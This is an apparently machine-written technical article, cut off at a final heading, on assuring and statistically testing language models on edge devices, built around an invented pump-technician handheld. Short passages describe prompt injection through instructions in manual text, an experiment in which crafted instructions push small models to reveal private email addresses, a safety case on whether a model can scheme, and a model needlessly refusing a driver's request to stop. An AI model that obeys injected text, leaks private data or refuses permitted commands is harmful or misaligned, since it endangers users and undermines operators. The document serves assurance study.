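# Assurance of language-model components on edge devices: evaluation, output checking and certification

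## What does it mean to assure a language-model component on a device?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Manufacturers now put these models inside phones, industrial handhelds and other equipment, where they run on the equipment's own processor rather than in a data centre. Engineers call this running at the edge, and they call the equipment an edge device. In most of these products, other software gives the model instructions, passes it the user's words and acts on the text it produces. The model, its instructions, its settings and that software together make up a language-model component.

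Assuring a language-model component on a device means showing, with evidence, that people have good reason to rely on it. Engineers have assured aircraft controls, railway signals and medical devices for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

In an invented example, a technician who services industrial pumps carries a rugged handheld assistant with no network connection. The technician speaks a request, a speech recogniser turns it into text, and a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) processes the text. The model then produces either one of twelve equipment commands, such as START_PUMP, CLOSE_VALVE or READ_PRESSURE, or a short free-text answer drawn from the pump's manual. A command goes straight to the pump's controller, whereas an answer appears on the screen and has an effect only through the technician who reads it.

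### Assurance, verification, validation and certification

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of an international standard on assurance vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The US standards agency NIST lists the same definition in its glossary. The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property and on the uncertainty about that value, and specifies the period and conditions in which it applies. "The assistant is reliable" is too vague to be a claim in this sense. A statement that comes close is "In its first year of use, with trained technicians speaking English, the assistant sends a wrong command in at most 1 of every 1,000 requests", but it doesn't include a limit on the uncertainty about that rate. The users,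 inputs and conditions specified in such a statement form the component's operating domain. Evidence for a claim can come from tests, inspections, simulations or audits, and it must be accompanied by an argument for why it supports the claim.

Verification and validation are two ways of gathering such evidence. NASA's *IV&V Overview* associates verification with the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation with "Are we building the right product?" Verification compares the component with its specification, the written statement of required behaviour. Validation compares both the component and the specification with the real need. Suppose the handheld's specification limits every answer to 40 words. A program can count the words in 5,000 test answers and report any that run over. If none do, that is evidence that the component meets the limit, though a later answer could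 still exceed it. Validation might then show that 40 words are too few for the steps that isolate a pump from its power supply, in which case the specification is bad even if the component meets it.

Certification is a formal statement, from an authorised or independent body, that something meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that testing and certification bodies share, reserves the word for statements by third parties, who are independent of the maker and have no interest as users. A maker's own statement is a "declaration", even if an outside consultant does the checking, so long as the maker controls the consultant. Under the standard, a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself. The standard also defines two of the words above differently: verification confirms claims about past events or existing results, and validation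 confirms that claims about an intended future use are plausible. Anyone who reads "validated" on a certificate therefore needs to know which vocabulary the issuer used.

### A claim about the model or a claim about the system

The sample claim about wrong commands concerns the whole assistant, not just the model inside it, and evidence for a claim about one may do little to support a claim about the other. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found the boundary between the two terms ambiguous. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system adds further components to a model, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*,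 similarly describes models as essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own.

On the handheld, either claim can be true while the other is false. The model may choose the correct command for every transcript it receives, yet the pump may still shut the wrong valve because the speech recogniser transcribed "thirteen" as "thirty". The model may also issue a command to open a valve under pressure, but the system stays safe if an interlock in the controller blocks it. Chains of models make the first problem worse. EconoTimes' *Arm describes offline translation using AI models on devices* (2026) describes an application from the chip designer Arm that links four models, which detect speech, transcribe it, translate the text and speak the result. If each stage succeeded on 99 of every 100 inputs and failed independently, the chain would succeed on about 96 of every 100 (0.99⁴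 ≈ 0.96).

At least one court case has depended on the distinction. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese court's conviction of the developers of an application called AlienChat for producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because the components around the model had elicited the output. Engineers can also leave the boundary unclear. In a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. Without that definition, nobody can tell which tests are relevant to the claim.

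The safety engineer Nancy Leveson holds that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of any single component, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies this view to AI. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) goes further and recommends accepting that the model is inherently unsafe and surrounding it with a layer of fixed rules that enforces the safety constraints. That advice suits the handheld's twelve commands, because someone can write rules for them. It helps less with free text, where few rules can separate a sound instruction from a dangerous one. A claim about the system therefore still depends at least on how often the model makes errors that no other part would catch.

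The division is also one between companies. The upstream developer trains a general model and can publish test results for it. The downstream company, which builds that model into a pump assistant, has to support the claim about the assistant, because only that company knows the microphone, the manual and the pump.

### How the model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

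p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Suppose the technician says "shut the bypass", and only three continuations have any real chance: CLOSE with a score of 3, STOP with 2 and READ with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%, so the component's output for the same request would begin with STOP roughly one time in four. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 88%, 12% and 0.2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%, and most software simply picks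 that token every time when the temperature is set to zero. This removes the random variation from sampling, but if STOP has the highest score when the technician means CLOSE, the component will make the same mistake every time.

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts generating. On the handheld, it would hold the list of twelve commands, the rules for using them, a passage from the manual and the transcript of the technician's words. Unlike ordinary software, which keeps its instructions in code, the model gets many of its instructions from English sentences in the prompt, and rewording one sentence can shift the probabilities of every later token. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, guidance for the agency's own projects, therefore tells projects to put prompts under version control along with models, data and guardrails. A test result for the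 handheld applies to one combination of weights (parameters), prompt and temperature. If any of these changes, someone has to show that the result still applies.

### Running at the edge

Local processing has three main advantages. It protects privacy, because a technician's speech need not leave the device. It reduces delay, because the request makes no round trip to a data centre. It also works without a connection. *Edge AI in wonderland* (Iodice, 2026) gives planes, trains and airports as examples of where this is useful, and a basement pump room is another.

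Several products already work this way. Google's Android Developers Blog (2026) reported in April 2026 that its Gemini Nano model was on more than 140 million devices. In June 2026 Apple announced a 3-billion-parameter model for its devices and a 20-billion-parameter one for its most capable hardware. The invented handheld also closely resembles real devices. Zebra Technologies (2023) demonstrated a language model on handheld computers for workers with no cloud connection, and TechIntelPro's *Zebra Unveils AI-Powered Hardware & Suite for Retail Frontline at NRF* (2026) describes two rugged Zebra handhelds with on-device AI processing. Morabito and Pau's *From Feasibility to Ecosystems* lists cars, healthcare and industrial plant among the sectors that now want specialised versions.

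Memory is the tightest limit on such devices. The weights alone of a 3-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up

3,000,000,000 × 16 bits = 48,000,000,000 bits = 6 gigabytes (GB),

since a byte has 8 bits. At 4 bits each, they take up a quarter of that, 1.5 GB. Engineers call this reduction in bits quantization, and Apple (2025) went as far as 2 bits for a model of about the same size, or roughly 0.75 GB by the same sum. The saving decides whether a model fits at all. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the smaller phone version of Google's Gemma 4 model needs about 1.3 GB after quantization and runs on phones with 6 GB of working memory. A 16-bit model of 3 billion parameters would fill such a phone before the operating system had loaded. The weights are also not the whole bill, because the device must hold intermediate results for every token in the prompt and the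 answer.

Apple's 20-billion-parameter model gets around the limit differently. The device keeps all the weights in flash storage and loads a subset for each request, so only 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at a time. This complicates assurance because two requests to the same phone may use partly different weights, and tests of one kind of request may leave some weights unused.

Each answer also takes time and battery power. A conventional model uses all its weights for every token, so the device must move them all from memory to the processor each time. If a handheld can move 50 GB per second, a 1.5 GB model needs at least 0.03 seconds per token, or about 1.8 seconds for a 60-token answer. The 6 GB version would need more than 7 seconds. Any safeguard that generates a second answer for comparison roughly doubles the wait and the battery use. Google's *The Pixel 11 series* (2026) advertises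 on-device AI tasks that run up to 3.5 times faster and use up to 3.5 times less energy. These are best-case ratios and don't give the seconds or battery charge per answer, so the pump company would have to measure both on its own hardware.

The last limit is on supervision. The operator of a model in a data centre can watch its outputs as they occur and withdraw a faulty version the same day. With an offline handheld, the operator cannot read the records or withdraw a faulty version until someone connects the device. The assurance claim should also cover the hardware. *Edge AI Systems Verification and Validation* (2025) argues that traditional methods do not fully cover systems that combine hardware, software, AI technology and data.

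### What can go wrong on the handheld

A command can fail in several ways:

- The model chooses the wrong one of the twelve, such as STOP_PUMP for CLOSE_VALVE.
- It chooses the right command with the wrong target, such as valve 8 for valve 3.
- It issues a command when the technician only asked a question, or was talking to a colleague.
- It produces something outside the list, such as SHUT_VALVE, which the controller cannot execute.

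One checkable requirement covers the first three:

> When a trained technician speaks English in background noise of up to 85 decibels, at most 1 in 1,000 requests results in the assistant sending the controller a command or target that the technician did not request.

To check it, the company needs an oracle, which is any way to decide whether a given output is acceptable. The company can use a set of recorded requests, each paired with the command that experienced technicians agree it calls for.

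A limit of one wrong command per 1,000 requests is not enough on its own. A handheld that takes 50 requests a day could send a wrong command every 20 working days and still comply. The average can also hide a high error rate on one command. If 1% of requests call for START_PUMP and the assistant gets 5% of those wrong, they add only 0.5 errors per 1,000 requests, which is within the limit. Separate limits for each command would be better, with the strictest for those that can injure someone. Under NASA's guidance, projects should keep AI out of safety-critical functions unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case and risk controls. An assistant that never sent any command would also pass, so the specification needs a limit on unanswered requests too.

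Free-text answers fail less visibly. The model may invent a torque setting, or copy a correct one from the section on a different pump. It may leave out a warning or put two steps in the wrong order. It may also answer fluently when the manual has nothing on the subject. A requirement that a program could check for each answer is:

> Every number, unit and part name in the answer appears in the manual passage that the assistant displays beside it, and the answer includes every marked warning from that passage word for word.

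This would catch the invented torque setting and the missing warning, but not a passage from the wrong section, two steps in the wrong order, or a missing "not". For example, if an unmarked line of the manual reads "do not open the bleed valve above 2 bar" and the answer drops the "not", every number, unit and part name still matches, so the answer passes verification and a technician who follows it may get hurt.

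## Why is a language model harder to assure than earlier machine learning?

Before language models, the machine learning in autonomous systems consisted mostly of classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Engineers have a detailed method for assuring classifiers. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the component's safety case.

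### A pedestrian detector, step by step

Engineers start with the vehicle. They list the ways in which a wrong output could hurt someone and derive a requirement that doesn't mention machine learning. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct positions.

The developers then turn the requirement into measurable quantities for the model. In the York example, the detector must recognise whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and it must locate what it finds to within 5 pixels in each camera frame. Both requirements apply across a defined range of lighting and to any pose. An accuracy of 0.93 can be enough for a safety function because a camera supplies many frames of the same scene. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning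 for Autonomous Systems* about a car's stop-sign detector, which has several chances to detect each sign.

Next come the data, which must be relevant to the place of use, complete across its conditions, accurately labelled and balanced between categories. Hawkins and colleagues show how to check completeness for road signs. With 43 types of sign, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 degrees of obstruction, there are

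43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations,

and a program can list every combination for which there is no picture. Some of the data serve only for verification. The people who collect these try to find realistic cases that will break the model, and they hide them from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to those particular pictures.

During training, the developers log their decisions and test successive candidate models. If the stop-sign detector misses signs mostly in bright sunlight, they collect more sunlit pictures and train again. Verification can then include deliberately worsening the conditions. Paterson and colleagues describe adding simulated fog until the detector's performance falls below the requirement, then comparing that fog level with the fog expected where the car will drive. In their example, the detector is deployed on an edge device whose software quantizes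 the model's weights, so the team repeats the verification tests on that device.

An inspector can follow this trail from a possible injury at a crossing to a requirement, a set of pictures, a training log, a test result and a chip.

### The same steps for the pump assistant

Paterson and colleagues note that their method is mainly for traditional components, not generative models such as language models. The company that makes the handheld pump assistant could still try to follow it. The scoping stage would apply unchanged, because a wrongly opened valve is equally dangerous whatever software opened it.

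The requirements stage works well for the twelve commands but poorly for the free-text answers, because the company has no complete oracle for them. Comparing an answer's wording with the manual's doesn't provide one. If the manual says to close valve 3 before opening the bleed valve, dozens of wordings are acceptable, and a program that counted shared words might rate "Open the bleed valve, then shut valve 3", which reverses the order, above a correct paraphrase.

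The data stage fails in two ways. The first is that nobody has a short list of the variations that matter in what technicians may say. Engineers can write such a list for a detector, even though a single high-definition colour frame holds about 6.2 million values. The stop-sign example uses rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage, with three or four levels each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Technicians, however, differ in accent and vocabulary, refer to things as "it", and ask questions that rest on mistakes. For example, the right answer to "Can I open three now that two is shut?" is different if valve 2 is in fact open.

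The other failure concerns the model's own training data. The pump company has never seen these data, so it can't check whether they were relevant, complete, accurate or balanced. It also can't show that its test questions are new to the model. If the manual and a few technicians' forums are on the public web, the training data may have included both the questions and the answers. The York method requires verification data to be independent of training data, but the company can only assume that its test questions meet this requirement.

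Training happened elsewhere too, for purposes unrelated to pumps. Developers of general models teach them to refuse some requests, and a refusal that makes sense in a chat window can be a fault in a machine. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model in a driving experiment refused when the driver said "Stop here please". When the pump company finds a fault like this, it cannot retrain the model from better data, as the detector's developers did to deal with sunlight. It can reword the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the company's own examples. Either change may disturb behaviour that was fine before. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can have unintended effects.

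Robustness is harder to verify for a language model than for an image detector. A detector is robust if small changes to the picture leave its answer unchanged. In text, a small change sometimes has to alter the answer, as when "open valve 3" becomes "don't open valve 3". A large change often should not, as when "shut the bypass" becomes "could you close off that bypass line for me". Testers therefore have no single parameter to vary, as they had with fog in images. They must decide for each rewording whether the answer should change, and a pass on one wording is only weak evidence that the model will pass on the next.

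Instructions and data also reach a language model as one stream of text. This matters on the handheld because a maintenance manual consists largely of instructions. If a technician asks how draining works, the prompt may contain the sentence "Open valve 3 fully before draining". The manual's author meant this for the technician, but it has the same form as a request to the assistant, and the model may respond with a command to open the valve. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by planting instructions in text that the model will read, which is called prompt injection. Detectors have a milder version of the problem. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) mentions small images that cause a classifier to misread a traffic sign when stuck on it. Such a sticker can change which category the classifier picks, but text in a prompt can change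 the task a language model performs.

The deployment stage transfers best to a language model. The company can repeat its tests on the finished handheld, as the York method requires, although the repeated tests are only as informative as the originals.

### Upstream and downstream

Several of these failures occur because the company that needs the evidence did not build the model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions of safety work that developed around this division. Downstream safety, the traditional kind, assesses a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads at certain speeds. Upstream safety concerns the general model apart from any one application, including whether it could evade human control or would explain how to make a bomb. A pump company cannot learn from good upstream results whether the model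 confuses valve 3 with valve 8.

Feakins and colleagues, who include an engineer from Jaguar Land Rover, define an upstream model as one built for many contexts, whose data and training are outside the control of the company using it. A carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector can require its supplier to follow good practice from data collection to testing, and to keep records throughout. For a general model, the carmaker lacks those records. It also has little access to the model's technical details, and one of its main means of control is to tell the model in plain words how to behave, which the paper notes some critics have likened to "a fox guarding the henhouse". Safety therefore depends more on the things the carmaker does control, which are its choice of model and what it monitors while the model runs.

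Feakins and colleagues mainly analyse closed models, which a company can reach only through the developer's service. If the pump company instead uses a model whose weights the developer has published, it holds the file and can freeze the version it tested, so the model on the technician's handheld is the same one that was tested. The company still lacks the training records, however, and Feakins and colleagues point out that even with open weights a company has limited ability to make targeted changes to a model.

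They leave open what a model's developer should owe the companies that use the model. This matters because whether those companies get the missing records depends largely on their contracts. A developer could describe its training data, disclose its training decisions and search the data for a customer's test questions. The other difficulties would remain even if every developer did so. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, observe that the way these models are developed can be too complex for established methods, which assume a known context.

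### What the detector's makers already faced

Classifiers were also hard to specify. Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 of a "semantic gap" between what people want from a component that replaces human judgement and what they write down. They thought it very hard to formalise a credible set of safety requirements for an open setting such as a public road, and harder still to formalise a complete one. Developers often use the data in place of a specification, which works poorly for accidents because they are rare in the data.

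Earlier machine learning had unreliable oracles as well. The York guidance cites a study of retinal scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when the researchers settled the correct diagnosis by having three specialists resolve their disagreements, rather than by taking a majority vote of the same three. Data could also be unrepresentative, as with a well-known model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the patients in the data were men. Developers also reused models trained for other purposes. In the stop-sign example, they start from weights that someone trained for an autonomous truck.

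No one could work out a classifier's reasoning from its weights either. Paterson and colleagues write that mathematical proof does not yet scale to the networks many industries use, and their open questions include how to choose precise safety metrics for ordinary classifiers.

Open-ended inputs, imperfect oracles and opaque weights are old difficulties that language models make worse, in some cases much worse. Two other difficulties seem to differ in kind. First, a detector's outputs come from a fixed set of categories and coordinates, so developers can at least count each type of error, but free text has no such set. Second, a language model can follow instructions that appear in its input, which a detector does not do.

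### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for trusting the model less

If opacity is an old problem, one response is that nobody should ever have relied on learned components. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have both worked on critical software for decades, come close to this view. They call their position the dependability perspective and reach it through the example of aircraft.

Catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft must be so rare that no one expects one in the life of the whole fleet, which means about one per billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a rate. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. A billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft are safe because engineers also examine the design until they have good reason to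 think it contains few or no faults, and that prior confidence makes each hour of testing stronger evidence. According to the report's figures, someone who is already 95% confident that a system has no faults can take n hours without failure as evidence that another 10n are likely.

This argument fails for learned components at the step where someone examines the design. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the outputs look right on the examples. Developers hope that the component will also behave well on similar inputs, but they cannot give a reason that an aircraft engineer could check. Without such a reason there is no prior confidence, and the testing is not enough without it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should minimise the trust they place in the learned part and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can assure by conventional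 means. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, whose adherents try to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. The York method mostly follows the trustworthiness perspective, though it also allows for redundancy elsewhere in the system. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives have merit and that real systems lie between them.

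Their argument is sound for functions that need failure rates as low as those of aircraft. It applies to the pedestrian detector as much as to the language model. The detector also shows the main practical difficulty with the argument, which is that a guard that protects pedestrians must itself detect them, and this usually takes more machine learning. A guard for free-text answers would likewise have to interpret them.

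Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that language models are harder to assure than other learned components because the makers of a general-purpose model don't know where people will use it, and so can't anticipate the hazards. That is true of the model's makers, but the pump company knows where its assistant will work and what each valve does. It can also remove whole classes of hazard by restricting the assistant to answering questions about pumps and sending twelve commands.

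Their other reason is that a language model has no explicit model of the world, such as a self-driving car's map of nearby vehicles, against which a guard could check a proposed action. They infer from this that language models are "completely unpredictable", which goes too far. They acknowledge in the same paper that implicit models of the world may emerge from training, and a component that chose the right command 999 times in 1,000 would be statistically quite predictable, even if no one could explain how it did so. Opacity alone is enough to support the case for minimising trust.

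### A narrow task at modest risk

The strongest objection to the dependability argument is that most equipment does not need as much assurance as an aircraft. If a wrong output causes only a nuisance or a small loss, a company may need to show only that errors are uncommon, which it can do by counting them. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that statistically valid testing could be adequate for applications that need only modest confidence, provided that someone justifies its assumptions.

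The handheld's commands are about the easiest case for assuring a language model. The possible outputs form a closed list, as do the valves and pumps that a command can name. The recorded requests, paired with the agreed commands, provide a test oracle. The company can freeze the weights, the prompt and the temperature. For this task the language model is in effect a text classifier, so most of the York method applies again, except the stages that depend on the training data.

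Meeting the assumptions still takes work. The test requests must be a random sample of what technicians say at the pump, not sentences that engineers made up. The oracle must be right, there must be enough tests, and future use must resemble past use. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this demanding even for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and say the usual benchmarking of AI systems does not meet these requirements. A sample of ordinary requests also contains few or no attacks, so a low error rate in the tests is very weak evidence that the system resists prompt injection.

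In their tentative scale, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to weak assurance, 1 in a million to modest and 1 in a billion to strong. Suppose the company sells 1,000 handhelds and each takes 50 requests a day. At 1 error per 1,000 requests, the fleet sends 50 wrong commands every day. At 1 per million, it sends one every 20 days. The lower standard may do for READ_PRESSURE, where the technician sees an unexpected reading and asks again, but not for opening a valve under pressure. The two positions are therefore compatible on one device, because the company can rely on counted errors where a mistake does little harm and use simple, well-understood protection for riskier commands.

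None of this helps with the free-text answers, which have neither a closed list nor a complete oracle. If choosing among the twelve commands is a narrow enough task to assure by counting, the company could instead train a small classifier on recordings that it collected and labelled itself, and keep full traceability from hazard to test result. Such a classifier would probably cope less well with phrases that no one had recorded. The language model's ability to handle those phrases is the main reason to prefer it, but they are also the inputs for which the company has the least evidence.

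## How much can testing show about how often the component fails?

Counting errors is the most promising way to assure the handheld's twelve commands, but a count of past errors doesn't by itself show how often the assistant will fail in future. Suppose the assistant handles 500 test requests without a mistake. Its true failure rate may be zero, but it may also be 1 in 300, because a component that fails that often would still pass all 500 tests about 19% of the time. Statistical methods can limit how high the failure rate could plausibly be, provided the company chooses and grades its tests in a particular way.

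### From test results to a confidence bound

The company first defines a distribution of inputs, that is, which requests can occur and how often. "Everything trained technicians say to the handheld in its first year" is such a distribution, although nobody can write it out in full. The company then draws requests from it randomly and independently and runs them on the finished handheld. An oracle marks each result right or wrong, and the company uses these marks to estimate how often the component fails.

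If the true failure rate is p, one test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a company runs n tests and sees no failures, it can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than p, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 1% for 300 tests and close to 3/n for large n. To claim a failure rate under 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the company needs 2,995 tests without a failure.

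The 95% describes how reliable the test method is. If many companies tested components with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 requests, about 5% of them would see no failures and wrongly pass the component. The 95% is not the probability that this particular handheld is good enough, which also depends on what the company knew beforehand.

When some tests fail, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For k failures in n tests, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

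Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. When k = 0, the equation reduces to the formula above. The same reasoning, applied to k or more failures, gives a lower limit. An interval with both limits normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The company can still claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 after one failure if it runs about 4,740 tests, and after two failures if it runs about 6,300.

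The company has to choose these numbers before testing. If it sees a failure, rewords the prompt and starts again with new requests, each new attempt gives a bad component another chance to pass. Five attempts raise that risk from 5% to about 23%. The zero-failure test also rejects many good components. One that fails once in 2,000 requests, half the allowed rate, passes only 22% of the time, and even one that fails once in 10,000 is rejected about one time in four. Allowing a few failures requires more tests but rejects fewer good components.

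Separate limits for each command multiply the number of tests. Twelve commands at 2,995 tests each require 35,940 tests, which take about 30 hours at three seconds per test. Collecting the requests is much harder than running them. If only 1% of real requests call for START_PUMP, the company must record about 300,000 requests to obtain 2,995 for that command.

### One in a million

To support a claim of at most 1 failure in a million requests, the component would have to pass about 3 million tests without a failure. One handheld would need 104 days to run them, and a hundred handhelds would need about a day. It would be harder for the company to obtain 3 million independent, realistic requests with known correct answers. A fleet of 1,000 handhelds taking 50 requests a day each would generate that many requests in 60 days, but technicians would already be relying on the product by then. For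 a claim of 1 failure in a billion, a single handheld would need about 285 years to run the tests.

Two 1993 papers, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, concluded that testing conventional software cannot establish failure rates as low as the most critical systems need. Butler and Finelli also considered building several versions that check each other. Two models that each fail once in 1,000 requests would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. But showing that they are independent at that level takes about as many tests as showing the one-in-a-million rate directly, and two language models trained on much the same web text are likely to make the same mistakes.

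### Writing the inputs down as a program

Real requests are scarce, so testers often generate artificial ones. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for doing this while keeping the statistics valid. A Lumos program starts from a graph, a network of things and the relations between them. It picks some of the things at random, using weights the programmer sets, and inserts them into a sentence template.

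In the medical example, the graph links drugs to the diseases they treat and to the diseases that make them dangerous. The program draws a drug and one disease of each kind, then generates a question about which drug treats the first disease and is unsafe with the second. The drawn drug is the expected answer, so the program can grade the response by matching text. A pump company could build a similar graph of valves, pumps and phrasings, with the correct command attached to each combination.

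The driving experiment used the same method with pictures. To test braking in the rain, the program chose either a barrier or an empty road, and a simulator rendered the scene from the car. The program then asked a model, "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?" It drew 200 scenes for each combination of task and weather and calculated a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The two models each had 7 billion parameters and always chose their most probable token. Chaudhary and colleagues obtained these limits on the share of correct answers:

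| Task | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

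The paper emphasises Qwen2-VL's drop from 83.2% to 6.0% correct on right turns and calls the answers unsafe. But the turn was always clear in this test, so every error was a refusal to make a safe turn. (The 83.2% can't come from exactly 200 scenes, since that would mean 166.4 correct answers.) Llava's braking result in clear weather seems more worrying. Random guessing would score 50%, and in one case Llava replied that the road was clear when a barrier stood in front of the car. The interval for this result combines missed barriers with needless stops, which have very different consequences, so a carmaker would want a separate bound for each.

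The privacy experiment shows how much a bound depends on the model's settings. Chaudhary and colleagues took ten prompts from the Enron email collection and preceded each with randomly assembled instructions designed to make a model reveal a private address. They tested two models small enough for a handheld device, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion. When they sampled one answer per prompt with the default settings, both models kept the address private between 94% and 99% of the time. They then used BEAVER, which calculates bounds on the probability of a violation for a single prompt, to cover every answer the model could give. The average lower and upper bounds on the probability of keeping the address private were 52% and 76% for Qwen3, and 39% and 90% for Llama.

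The paper's headline figure, that Qwen3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information, comes from the second calculation. It doesn't apply to the default settings users would have, which make many improbable answers rarer or impossible.

A Lumos program guarantees that its samples are independent, which is difficult to achieve with recordings of real people. The bound still applies only to the distribution that the programmer wrote. If technicians say things that no template contains, 10,000 tests without a failure provide no evidence about how the component handles them.

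### When another model does the grading

Text matching can grade commands and multiple-choice answers but not the handheld's free-text answers. People can grade those, but slowly, so developers often use a judge model. Judge models make mistakes, which the company has to correct for.

Let p be the true failure rate, t the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and f the share of acceptable answers that it flags wrongly. The share of all answers that it flags, q, consists of detected failures and false alarms:

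q = p·t + (1 − p)·f, so p = (q − f) / (t − f)

If the judge flags 3% of answers, detects 90% of bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones, the true failure rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. About two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how accurately f is estimated. Suppose people check 1,000 acceptable answers and find that the judge flagged 20 of them. The Clopper-Pearson interval for f then runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Even if the company knew q and t exactly, the true failure rate could be anything from zero to about 2%.

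Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this correction into a test that allows for the uncertainty. People grade a small set of answers, the judge grades the same set, and the comparison gives estimates of t and f. The judge then grades a much larger set alone. To show that the failure rate is below a limit α, the company converts α into the share of flags it would produce, α′ = f + (t − f)·α, and subtracts a safety margin. The component passes if q is below

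α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α²·t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − α)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ ]

where N is the number of answers that the judge graded alone, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and acceptable answers that people identified. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of passing a component that should fail. The three terms under the root allow for chance in q, t and f. If people have graded few answers, the last two grow and the test becomes stricter.

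In simulations with 100 human-graded answers and 10,000 judge-graded ones, the method controlled the risk of a false pass and, when the judge was accurate, passed good models more often than human grading alone. Experiments with toxicity classifiers and a 7-billion-parameter text generator gave broadly similar results. Prediction-powered inference, a competing family of methods, usually passed good models even more often, but it doesn't provide the judge's two error rates, which help a company choose between judges. Feng and colleagues describe the 5% as guaranteed, but it is approximate with small samples because their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes.

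The simulations used a limit of 25%, far above 1 in 1,000. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the judge from the example above would flag 2% of answers from a flawless component and 2.088% from one exactly at the limit. By the formula, telling these apart takes about 68,000 acceptable answers graded by people, even if the judge grades an unlimited number more. Without a judge, people could show that the failure rate is below the limit by grading 2,995 answers and finding no failures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that rarer failures require a better judge and that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare. For now, judge models are useful for measuring common faults in free text, but much less useful for showing that a dangerous fault is rare.

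The judge's detection rate can also vary by fault. A judge may detect nearly every invented torque setting but miss most cases of a dropped "not". If the human-graded set contains mainly torque errors, the company will overestimate t for the dropped "not", the fault that can injure someone.

### A certificate for the judge itself

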